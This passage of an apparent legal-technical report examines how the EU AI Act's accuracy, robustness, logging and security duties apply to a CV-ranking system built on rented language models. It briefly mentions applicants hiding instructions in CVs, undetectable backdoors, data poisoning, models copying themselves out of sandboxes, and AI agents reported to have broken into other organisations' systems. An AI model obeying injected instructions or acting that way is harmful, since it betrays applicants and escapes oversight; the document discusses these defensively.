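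If an AI system ranks 3,000 applications and a rejected applicant wants to know what score she got and why, a record made at the time is better evidence than rerunning the system. Her rank is especially hard to recreate because it depends on the other 2,999 applications. If fifty of those applicants have since had their data erased, she may move from 41st to 38th even though no score has changed.

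A regulator needs repeatable tests. If a software company declares a recall of 90 per cent, an authority that repeats the test on the same version and the same data should get that figure or one very close to it.

Repeatable training matters mainly to the provider. For example, a provider that suspects a source of hiring records has been poisoned can retrain the model without that source and compare the two models. The provider learns nothing from this comparison if two models trained on the same records differ just as much.

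A court may need a conclusion that does not depend on the original test data. If prejudiced recruiters labelled the test applications, repeating the test will give the same misleadingly good result every time. An expert who collects new applications and has other recruiters judge them might find the prejudice.

### Where the duty enters the law

The word "reproducible" does not appear in the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15), in Annex IV on technical documentation or in recital 27, so any duty of reproducibility has to come from other wording.

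The closest requirement to reproducibility is in Article 15, which demands that systems perform "consistently". But steady overall figures can hide changes for individuals. Suppose a system finds 135 of the same 150 suitable applicants in every run but misses a different 15 each time. Its recall stays at 90%, but the result for any one applicant depends on the run.

Annex IV requires test reports to be signed, which identifies who vouches for the result, but another person needs the same model, data and settings to repeat the test. The Act does not clearly oblige the provider to keep all of these. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, a provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality management system documentation, the EU declaration of conformity, and any decisions and approved changes from notified bodies for ten years after release. The list does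 not include the model or its training data, so in 2035 an authority could have a signed report on the 2028 version but no way to check it.

The six-month minimum for a provider's logs is much shorter. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the period must also be appropriate to the system's purpose, unless other law provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* gives the same rule for deployers under Article 26. Six months may be too short for hiring. If the chain takes four months to fill its posts and a rejected applicant complains three months later, the log of her ranking may already have been deleted. The company could have met the six-month minimum but failed to keep the logs for an appropriate period.

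#### The draft logging standard

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it specifies what they must record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other systems, more detail should come from prEN 18229-1, a draft logging standard listed in the iTeh Standards online catalogue. CEN and CENELEC put it out for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish it at the end of May 2027, six months before the requirements apply to hiring.

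The draft treats any change of state or circumstances as an event, such as a change in inputs, accuracy, security status or data quality. An expected change that does not happen also counts. The logs must help identify risks and possible substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both provider and deployer. The provider decides how much traceability the system needs, based partly on the harm it could do. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until somebody can identify and attribute it. A lost job may well count as irreversible, because someone else now has the post.

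The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a lower standard than being able to reproduce an output. For example, a log could show that the approved version ranked 3,000 applications on 4 March without a fault, yet not contain any applicant's score. The definition also does not mention applicants or deployers, although Article 86 obliges deployers to explain certain decisions to the people affected.

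#### The rule for medical software

Section 17.1 of Annex I to the EU Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to design software for "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. The rule covers software that is a medical device or part of one, whether or not it uses AI.

The rule sets no numerical limit, so the necessary precision depends on the task. If a program's measurement of a tumour varies by three millimetres between runs on the same scan, a doctor comparing two scans cannot tell whether the tumour has grown by two millimetres. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for software that ranks job applicants, although a variation of two points could prevent somebody from getting an interview.

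### Why identical runs differ

Some of the variation in training is deliberate. The software usually gives a model's weights random starting values and shuffles the training records. It generates these random choices from a number called a *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Fixing the seed therefore removes this source of variation, as long as the records and the software also stay the same.

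The order of the records matters because a model adjusts as it processes them. For example, a weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each value in turn ends at 0.25 if the values are 1 and then 0, but at 0.5 if they are 0 and then 1.

Rounding is harder to control. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, has a two-line example:

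(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it normally stores only a limited number of digits. Adding 0.1 to a twenty-one-digit number leaves that number unchanged, so subtracting the same number afterwards gives 0. If the large numbers cancel out first, the result is 0.1. In another example, a program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results, all very close to the true sum of zero.

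Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide a long sum among many small processing units. In some training calculations, each unit adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on which units finish first. As a result, two training runs with the same seed and records can gradually diverge.

### How a busy server changes an answer

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally picks one partly by chance. At "temperature zero" it always takes the most probable token, which should make its answers to the same prompt identical, but in practice they often differ. Thinking Machines Lab found that the calculations that produce an answer do not usually depend on which processing unit finishes first, so this common explanation for the differences is mostly wrong. Multiplying the same two large tables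 of numbers on one GPU gave the same result all 1,000 times.

The more important cause is other people's requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes from moment to moment. To keep the whole GPU busy, the software divides the sums differently for small and large batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a sum of four terms. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4, 4 and 4. In a small batch, one unit adds 1,230 and 4 and rounds the result to 1,230, while another adds 4 and 4 to get 8. These add to 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. In a large batch, a single unit adds the numbers in turn and rounds back to 1,230 after each addition.

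A small difference like this matters when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one run in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run, "have" was ahead, by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. One different word may also change the rest of the answer, because the model generates each word based on those before it.

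Thinking Machines Lab asked a large model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

If the ranking system uses a language model, the same CV could score differently depending on how busy the server is. When the chain reruns a single application six months later, the server will probably not process it in the same batches as before, so the score may change.

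#### How large the effect is

Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small model that reasons at length before answering had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on a mathematics competition across the twelve combinations. The variation disappeared with a 32-bit format, which keeps more digits.

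The competition has only thirty questions, so each changed answer moves the score by more than three points. On a test of 500 questions, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. Models that answered without long reasoning also varied less on the competition, by just under two points. A provider that tests a reasoning model on a small set of applications should therefore be especially careful with a result from one run.

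Some differences come from the input rather than from arithmetic. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, noticed that the standard template for one model inserts the current date into its hidden instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, this made answers differ between GPUs for up to 37.6 per cent more of the questions, which looked like a hardware problem. The software company should therefore store the complete text that the model received, because the CV alone is not enough to repeat the run.

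### The price of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out the same. The rewritten calculations were slower. A smaller model normally took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, but it took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

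Losses were larger in other tests. In *LLM-42* (2026), Gond, Kamath and colleagues ran eleven requests together, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second because the server used the slower method for all eleven. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 per cent.

Both groups propose faster methods. Gond and colleagues let the model write at full speed, then recalculate the text in blocks of fixed size and go back whenever a token differs. Only requests that need a repeatable answer need this extra computation. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then keep the batch at one size by filling empty places with dummy requests. Their method was 15 to 324 per cent faster than the earlier deterministic method, and it suits jobs in which every request must be repeatable, such as ranking applications.

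Zhao and colleagues support their method with a mathematical argument and an experiment, but the experiment checked at most eight tokens of each answer. The answers about Feynman first diverged at the 103rd token, so a longer test would be more convincing. Their guarantee holds only for the same hardware and software. Cooper and colleagues address that limitation by fixing the order of addition on every chip. The main calculations then gave identical results on three generations of GPU, although other parts of the model could still differ.

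Whether this slowdown is reasonable depends on the use. If the system normally ranks 3,000 applications in an hour, a 74 per cent loss of throughput would stretch that to just under four hours. Such a slowdown would hardly be acceptable for a public chatbot, but a chain that collects applications for weeks can wait until the next morning for the ranking. Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, already offer a deterministic mode, so a provider that runs its own model would struggle to argue that it cannot produce repeatable scores. A provider that rents a model over the internet usually cannot control the batches, and the supplier may also change the model.

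### Equally accurate models can choose different people

Suppose the company trains its system twice with different seeds, and each model makes the right yes-or-no decision for 90 per cent of the 3,000 applicants. Each is then wrong about 300 people. The models agree on everyone if they are wrong about the same 300, but disagree on 600 applicants, or 20 per cent, if their errors don't overlap at all. If their errors are independent, they would disagree on about 18 per cent.

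For anyone in the disputed group, the result depends on which random seed the company happened to use. The company can reuse that seed to give the person the same answer every time, but the choice of seed is still arbitrary.

Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose training many models of similar accuracy and calculating a conflict ratio for each person:

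conflict ratio = smaller number of votes / number of models

If 110 of 200 models shortlist an applicant and 90 reject her, the ratio is 90/200 = 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5. If 198 reject her and two do not, it is 0.01. The company can also report the share of applicants whose ratio is above a chosen limit. For example, if 240 of the 3,000 have a ratio above 0.4, the models are seriously divided over 8 per cent of applicants.

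Changing only the seed and a few settings may not reveal how much models conflict. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half of the cases were impossible to decide from the information given. They trained 10,000 models on the same records, varying only the seed and settings, and these models agreed far too often on the undecidable cases. A group of 200 models, each trained on a different random sample of the records, came close to the true level of conflict.

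The paper counted models as similar if their accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best. That margin is too wide for hiring, because some of the disagreement between models then comes from some being less accurate. The company should use a narrower margin, perhaps one or two points.

Frohnapfel and colleagues also argue that the Act already calls for this kind of information, since Article 13 and Annex IV refer to accuracy for "specific persons". The full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", which a court might well read as meaning kinds of people. A provider normally doesn't know who will apply to its customers, so Frohnapfel and colleagues propose giving deployers a tool that calculates the ratio for each applicant. They accept that this goes beyond deployers' current obligations.

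The tool would still be useful, because the chain could have a recruiter read every application with a high ratio. A low ratio is weaker evidence, because if all 200 models had learned from prejudiced records to avoid people with career gaps, they would all reject a good applicant who had one.

### Success on every try

If a language model extracts the work history from a CV correctly on 95 per cent of tries, and its errors are independent, the chance that it succeeds on the same CV eight times in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. A model that always fails on one CV in twenty and always succeeds on the rest also has a 95 per cent success rate, but it gets 95 per cent of CVs right in all eight tries. An employer therefore cannot tell from the average success rate on single tries which kind of failure to expect.

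Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measure the difference. Their benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. They asked each of 18 models every question six times. Their measure of consistency, pass^k, is the chance that k answers drawn at random from those six are all right. If c of n answers are right,

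pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With five right answers out of six, single-try accuracy is 83 per cent. The chance that at least one of four answers is right is 100 per cent, but the chance that all four are right is only 5/15, or 33 per cent. For a whole family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the results for its four questions, so success means sixteen right answers out of sixteen.

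The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 per cent on the family measure. Small differences between models on single tries also grew when consistency was measured. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single tries (97.8 to 91.2 per cent) and by 29.4 points on consistency (92.4 to 63.0 per cent). A customer who compared only the single-try figures would badly underestimate the difference in consistency.

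If errors were independent, a model with 97.8 per cent accuracy per try would answer about 70 per cent of questions correctly on all sixteen tries. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Deterministic calculation would not correct these errors, which already recur on every try, and it would make each varying answer either always right or always wrong.

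These percentages do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use, since Kelly and colleagues selected questions that some model had already got wrong. More than half of the questions also include an image. People were not perfectly consistent either. Four people tried one question from each of the 136 families, and all four were right on only 86 of these questions.

The software company could adapt the method to its own product by saving each of 200 test CVs in four layouts, running every version four times, and counting how many applicants get the correct decision all sixteen times. This figure should appear beside the ordinary accuracy in the instructions for use, because an employer will otherwise assume that a system with 95 per cent accuracy decides correctly for 95 per cent of applicants, however their CVs are laid out.

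### What to record and how exact to be

| What to record or fix | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The full input, including hidden instructions and the date | Running the same case again |
| Versions of the model and software, with all settings and cut-offs | Using the same system for the rerun |
| Seeds and the order of training records | Repeating the training as closely as possible |
| GPU type, number format and batch size | Explaining small differences in scores |
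| Data lineage: the source of each record and every later change | Finding out what a model learned from |
| Each score and rank, and any change a recruiter made | Answering a complaint without a rerun |

A *container*, which packages a program with the exact versions of the other software it needs, helps with several of these. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* links containers to consistent performance under Article 15(1) and to robustness under Article 15(4). It also links experiment tracking, which automatically records the settings and results of each training run, to the duty to declare accuracy. But a container does not fix the type of GPU or the number of other requests on the server, so a company that relies on it alone may still get different scores.

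The law could require *exact repeatability*, meaning identical output every time, or *statistical repeatability*, meaning output that varies only within a stated limit. An exact standard is easy to check, since any difference means something has changed. It also protects applicants near the cut-off, for whom a tenth of a point can matter. According to Cooper and colleagues, audits in finance, healthcare and law depend on being able to recreate a model's output exactly.

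Exact repeatability ties a system to particular hardware and software, which may be impossible to obtain ten years later. It can also hide uncertainty. If a model would shortlist an applicant in 52 runs out of 100, a single fixed answer makes a near tie look like a firm decision. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference altogether and treats variation as an essential part of how language models work. This view supports studying the variation during testing, but it doesn't justify letting the variation decide who gets an interview.

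For tests and training, a statistical standard is enough. The company could rank the same 3,000 applications ten times and count the applicants who make the shortlist in some runs but not others. If there are 60, it can report that 2 per cent of decisions are unstable and have recruiters read those applications. Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the average and spread of results across several runs, or using 32-bit calculation for a single run. Requiring bit-for-bit identical retraining would be expensive and do little for applicants, because an identical model repeats the same mistakes.

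Systems used to make decisions about individuals should keep an exact record of each decision, even if rerunning the calculation could give a slightly different score. An applicant or a court needs the score used in the decision, not a new score within two points of it. The word "consistently" in Article 15 is reasonably compatible with the statistical standard, but no provision expressly requires a hiring system to log each applicant's input, model version and score. CEN and CENELEC could add those three items to the logging standard before they publish it.

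## Systems built on general-purpose models

A software company that rents a language model cannot keep a copy of it and may not learn when the supplier changes it. Punzi and colleagues describe a recruitment system in which another company's model reads the CVs and job descriptions, scores the applicants and helps to draw up the shortlist. A software company that builds its ranking system this way has to declare and maintain a level of accuracy that depends largely on the supplier's model.

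### Who is responsible for what

The software company is still the provider of the high-risk system, so it must meet all of Article 15, even when an error comes from the rented model.

The model's developer has separate duties under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many systems. These duties depend on the model's capabilities, not on how customers use it. The developer must protect the model against attack only if it poses *systemic risk*, meaning that its capabilities are among the most advanced and could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

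| | Accuracy | Robustness | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the ranking system | appropriate level, declared to the customer | "as resilient as possible" | appropriate level |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | no explicit duty | no explicit duty | "adequate" level |
| Developer of another general-purpose model | no explicit duty | no explicit duty | no explicit duty |

The middle row may apply to few developers. The experts who drafted the security part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to these duties, assumed it would apply to only five to fifteen companies. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. The software company should ask its supplier which row applies, because the Act may require no protection for a smaller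 model.

### Why model developers have no robustness duty

Article 55, which sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk, does not mention faults or changed conditions. Nolte and colleagues conclude that no developer of a general-purpose model has to make it withstand noisy data or inputs unlike those it was trained on. The supplier would not breach Article 55 by releasing a version that reads two-column CVs badly, but the software company might breach Article 15 by continuing to sell rankings based on that version.

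The Act does not explain the omission. Nolte and colleagues suggest that it may result from difficult negotiations, since the Commission's 2021 proposal did not cover general-purpose models and legislators added them later, amid wide media attention.

There is also a practical reason, since robustness depends on the task and a general-purpose model has no single task. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines a model with particular tools and a particular setting. This is a good reason not to require the same level of robustness from every model, but it hardly justifies having no duty at all. Spelling mistakes and badly scanned pages cause trouble in almost any use, and usually only the developer can retrain the model to cope with them. Legislators could at least have required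 developers to publish test results on a common set of damaged inputs.

### Whether "adequate" means less than "appropriate"

Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, while Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level. Nolte and colleagues consider two readings. In ordinary English, "adequate" means good enough, while "appropriate" means right for the situation, which may call for more. A lower standard for models would make some sense, because a developer cannot foresee every use of a model, while the provider of a hiring tool knows roughly who might attack it and why.

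The other reading is that the words mean the same thing. Recital 115 uses both words in one sentence about protecting models, and the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions of the Act each use the same word in both articles. This reading is stronger because all language versions of an EU law are equally authentic and the Court of Justice tries to reconcile them.

The same standard can still lead to different protection, because the two articles address different risks. A developer might guard its model well against thieves who want to build weapons with it, but do nothing about job applicants who hide instructions in their CVs.

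### The Code's security commitments

Recital 115 lists the threats to a model as accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks and theft. Nolte and colleagues read "cyberattacks" as including the attacks listed in Article 15, such as data poisoning. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) focuses more narrowly, in its Commitment 6, on unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, and most of that commitment's detailed measures protect the model's weights. Jailbreaks come under a separate commitment on safety.

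A developer that signs the Code first defines a "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, and insiders. The developer then adopts measures to meet the goal:

| Threat | Measure in the Code |
|---|---|
| Forgotten copies of the weights | A register of every device and location that stores them |
| Copying to an outside device | Access controls, with an alert when somebody tries |
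| Theft from storage or in transit | Encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys in a security chip |
| Theft while the model is running | Decryption only into temporary memory, and isolated hardware where appropriate |
| Misuse of permitted access | Authorisation for named people and software, checked at least every six months |
| Dishonest staff | Background checks and training |
| A model that copies itself out | Sandboxes that isolate it from other systems |
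| Sabotage of training | Checks of the training data for signs of tampering |

The Code also recommends limiting how fast data can leave any interface that has access to the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte and the interface can send only one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice.

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must explain the replacement in a report to the AI Office. The report must also describe the signatory's Security Goal, all its security measures and how they meet the goal, and include any available reports from outside security reviewers. Signatories normally submit the report by the time the model goes on the market, though a signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days late. Signatories also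 commit to running frequent simulated attacks, rewarding outsiders who find weaknesses and having a team that responds to alarms.

The software company has no general right to read this report, so it learns little from the Code about how well its supplier protects the model. Commitment 6 also does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, presumably because stealing an inferior model adds little danger to the world. But a hiring company may keep using an old model because it has tested that model thoroughly, and after a year or two downloadable models may well have overtaken it. The old model can then lose the protection of Commitment 6, although tampering with it would harm applicants as much as before.

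The Act lets developers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards exist, but it reserves the presumption of conformity for those standards. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore overstate the Code's effect when they write that following it brings this presumption. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

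### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models must publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter text that would have required reasonable technical, administrative and physical protections, including against sophisticated attackers. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law applies from January 2027 and closely follows California's approach of requiring developers to publish a framework. It remains stricter on reporting, giving developers 72 hours to report safety incidents,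 while California normally allows 15 days.

Neither state prescribes particular measures such as encryption, so the security provisions mainly hold developers to the measures they describe. The Code goes further by listing measures and requiring developers to justify each departure. A developer can use one document to address much of what the Code and the state laws require, and METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template that draws on both the Code and SB 53. The state laws contain no specific provisions for a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model.

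### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Its AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict access to the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission also adopted procedural rules on 20 July, which cover evaluations through the same kind of programming interface that customers use (Sorainen, *European legal update*, 2026).

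Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions on Article 55. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relying on a Euronews report, describes requests to those two companies about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The AI Office sent these requests after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems and after it found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

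The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets providers like the software company report a developer that breaches Articles 53 to 55, for example by withholding documentation it must give them. The Commission's page appears to list cybersecurity among the duties of all developers, but Article 55 imposes it only for models with systemic risk. The Commission treats complaints confidentially but does not accept anonymous ones, so a small company may hesitate to accuse its only supplier. The channel also does not help if a model has become worse at reading CVs, since that breaches none of the three articles.

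Enforcement also creates a new risk for the supplier's customers. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman mentioned restricting, withdrawing or even recalling models in extreme cases. If the Commission took any of these steps against the model behind the ranking system, the software company could lose the model without having done anything wrong.

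### When the supplier changes or withdraws the model

Customers may get no notice before a general-purpose model gets worse. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some answers from its Claude models worse. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8 per cent of that model's requests on 5 August and, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests, 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic published an account of the faults in September and acknowledged that its evaluations had not caught the problem.

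In the other case, the supplier withdrew access deliberately. Windsurf, which sells a programming assistant, announced in early June 2025 that Anthropic had cut off nearly all its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. The press had reported that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and one of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to seek capacity from other companies that host the models, and some of its users lost access.

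Neither case involved hiring, but similar events would affect the ranking system. A silent fault could make the declared accuracy wrong while the system appears to work normally. A sudden withdrawal of the model would stop the rankings and might also make the fallback plan fail. Restoring last month's version of the product would not help if that version calls a model the supplier no longer offers, because the company's backup contains its code and settings but not the rented weights.

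#### Pinned versions

Suppliers often let customers *pin* a version, which means requesting a particular dated model instead of the newest one. The software company should do this, because otherwise the supplier could replace the model while a vacancy is open, leaving the company to compare applicants scored by two different models.

Pinning a model version does not protect against every change. Customers who had pinned Claude Sonnet 4 could still receive worse answers in August 2025, because the fault was in the servers, not the model's weights. A pinned version is also available only until the supplier retires it.

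To detect silent changes, the company could send the same 200 test CVs to the model every day and compare the scores with earlier ones, allowing for normal variation between runs. A fault that affects 16 per cent of requests at random will affect about 32 of the CVs, but a day's test has a one in five chance of completely missing a fault that affects only 0.8 per cent. The company should also spread the requests over the day, since a test at 3 a.m. may miss a fault that appears only when the servers are busy.

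#### Retesting after a change

When the supplier announces a new version, the company needs to retest the whole system, not just the model. Suppose the system shortlists everyone who scores at least 70, which gives 300 people, including 135 of the 150 suitable applicants. The new model ranks the applicants in the same order but gives everyone four more points. If 120 people previously scored at least 66 but less than 70, the shortlist grows to 420. If ten of the newcomers are suitable, precision falls from 45 to 35 per cent and recall rises from 90 to 97 per cent. The declared figures are then wrong, even though the ranking has not changed.

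In this case, the company can restore the old shortlist by raising the cut-off to 74. Other changes may require new instructions for the model or corrections to the software that reads its answers. Punzi and colleagues suggest keeping records of version control, fallback mechanisms, monitoring for unusual outputs and, for open models, tests that detect any loss of performance after a change. If the company wants to switch versions without a new conformity assessment, it should describe the switch and the tests in its original plan for future changes.

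#### A second model

Keeping another supplier's model ready also protects against outages. If each model is unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time, a company that relies on one loses about 44 hours of service a year. If the company can switch between two models that fail independently, both are unavailable at once for only about 13 minutes a year. The benefit is much smaller if both suppliers use the same cloud data centre.

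A company can usually manage without its hiring system for a few hours, so a second model is more useful when the company permanently loses access to the first. If testing a replacement takes three weeks and the supplier gives five days' notice, the company has no tested model for 16 days. It can avoid this gap by testing the second model in advance, with its own cut-off and declared accuracy, and repeating the tests whenever either model changes. After a switch, it should re-rank all the applications for each open post.

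Alternatively, the company can run an open-weight model on its own servers. The supplier cannot switch it off or change it, and the company can include the weights in its backup. But the company itself must secure the model, and it may have to accept lower accuracy. Punzi and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which closed models continued to outperform open ones.

### Written agreements with the supplier

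Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

For the ranking system, a useful agreement would cover at least these points:

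- permission to use the model for hiring
- how long the supplier will keep each version available, and how much notice it will give before retiring one
- early access to new versions for testing
- prompt notice of faults and security incidents that may have affected the answers
- known weaknesses, such as languages or document layouts that the model handles badly.

Permission matters because some suppliers restrict high-risk uses in their terms. The notice period should be longer than the time the company needs to test a replacement. An agreement can entitle the company to compensation if the supplier breaks it, but the company remains responsible for complying with Article 15. The compensation also does not help an applicant whom a faulty model ranked too low.

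The Act encourages the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues found that it had not yet published any. Companies can borrow from the model clauses that the Commission supported for public purchases of AI, or from samples by the Society for Computers and Law. A large bank may persuade a supplier to accept such terms, but a small software company will more likely have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

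### Whether system providers can carry this duty

Punzi and colleagues argue that providers cannot gather the evidence they need without more information from model developers. The Act gives the AI Office and national authorities access to detailed documentation of how a developer trained its model and why it made its main design choices (Annex XI). Companies that build on the model must prove compliance but receive only a less detailed subset (Annex XII), and developers may protect trade secrets. The Code's documentation form largely follows this division.

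One reply is that providers choose their components. A lift manufacturer that buys its brakes is still responsible for the lift, and if it cannot find out whether a brake is safe, it should buy a different one. The software company can also test the model on real job applications, which would be a far better way to learn about its recall for shop assistants than reading a description of the training process.

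This reply is right about accuracy and most kinds of robustness, but tests miss some problems. The company cannot tell whether its test CVs were in the model's training data, which would make the results look too good. It is very unlikely to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger, and no test can show that the supplier will retire the model next month. Choosing another supplier does not solve these problems if all the leading suppliers offer similar terms.

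The company therefore needs only the few facts that the developer alone has, not everything in Annex XI. The most important are advance notice of changes, prompt notice of faults, and an account of how the developer checked its training data. Article 25(4) is broad enough to cover all of these, and model contract terms from the AI Office would help small providers get them. A provider that cannot get even notice of changes to a general-purpose model should not build a hiring system on it, however well the model performs in tests.

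## How compliance is assessed and what follows a failure

The software company will decide for itself whether its ranking system complies with Article 15. No outsider has to read its test reports before the product goes on sale, so officials may not read them until someone complains.

### Who assesses the system

Article 43 of the AI Act provides two main procedures for assessing compliance. Either the provider assesses its own system through internal control (Annex VI), or a notified body assesses it under Annex VII.

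Hiring tools and all other listed uses except biometrics go through internal control. The provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can write as a substitute. Most of the standards do not exist yet, so for now such a provider would need a notified body. AI in regulated products goes through the product's usual assessment, such as the one for medical devices, with the AI Act's requirements added.

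#### Internal control

The software company has to check three things. First, its written procedures for design, testing, data, record-keeping and incident reports (its quality management system) must meet Article 17. Second, its technical documentation must show that the ranking system meets Articles 8 to 15. Third, the way it developed the ranking system and monitors it after release must match that documentation.

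A company can fail the last check even if its rankings are excellent. Suppose it has documented that two engineers approve every change to the training data, but the log shows that one engineer approved her own changes in March. The company must correct its practice or its documentation, and find out whether the March changes did any harm.

After a successful assessment, the company signs the EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. Annex VI sets no minimum number of tests and does not require the person who checks the file to be independent of the developers. The company should still choose someone who did not build the model and whose bonus does not depend on the release date.

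#### A notified body

A notified body also examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, but it can then go further. The provider must give it full access to the training, validation and test data if the body needs this for its task. The body can demand more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can demand access to the model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons.

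This order protects trade secrets, but a backdoor leaves no trace in the documents or in ordinary test results, so the notified body may never find a reason to ask for the model.

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, valid for up to four years for listed uses and up to five for regulated products. If the notified body refuses a certificate because of the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system and may test the AI system again.

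Market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, have similar powers over systems that providers assessed themselves through internal control. They can see the documentation and data, and can demand the source code if audits and tests are not enough. A rejected applicant can complain to them under Article 85.

### The file the company needs

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. For Article 15, the software company's file might look like this:

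| Point in Annex IV | What the company puts in | What an assessor should ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1: general description | Kinds of job, languages, file formats and versions | Do the tests cover all of them? |
| 2(a) to (c): development and design | Text extraction, the model, its supplier and how the parts connect | Which parts can the company not inspect? |
| 2(f): planned changes | Quarterly retraining and its limits | Is each change specific enough to test? |
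| 2(g): testing | Signed reports on clean files, scans, missing pages and changed wording | Who judged the test applications? |
| 2(h): cybersecurity | A measure for each listed attack, or a reason why it does not matter | Has anyone attacked the finished system? |
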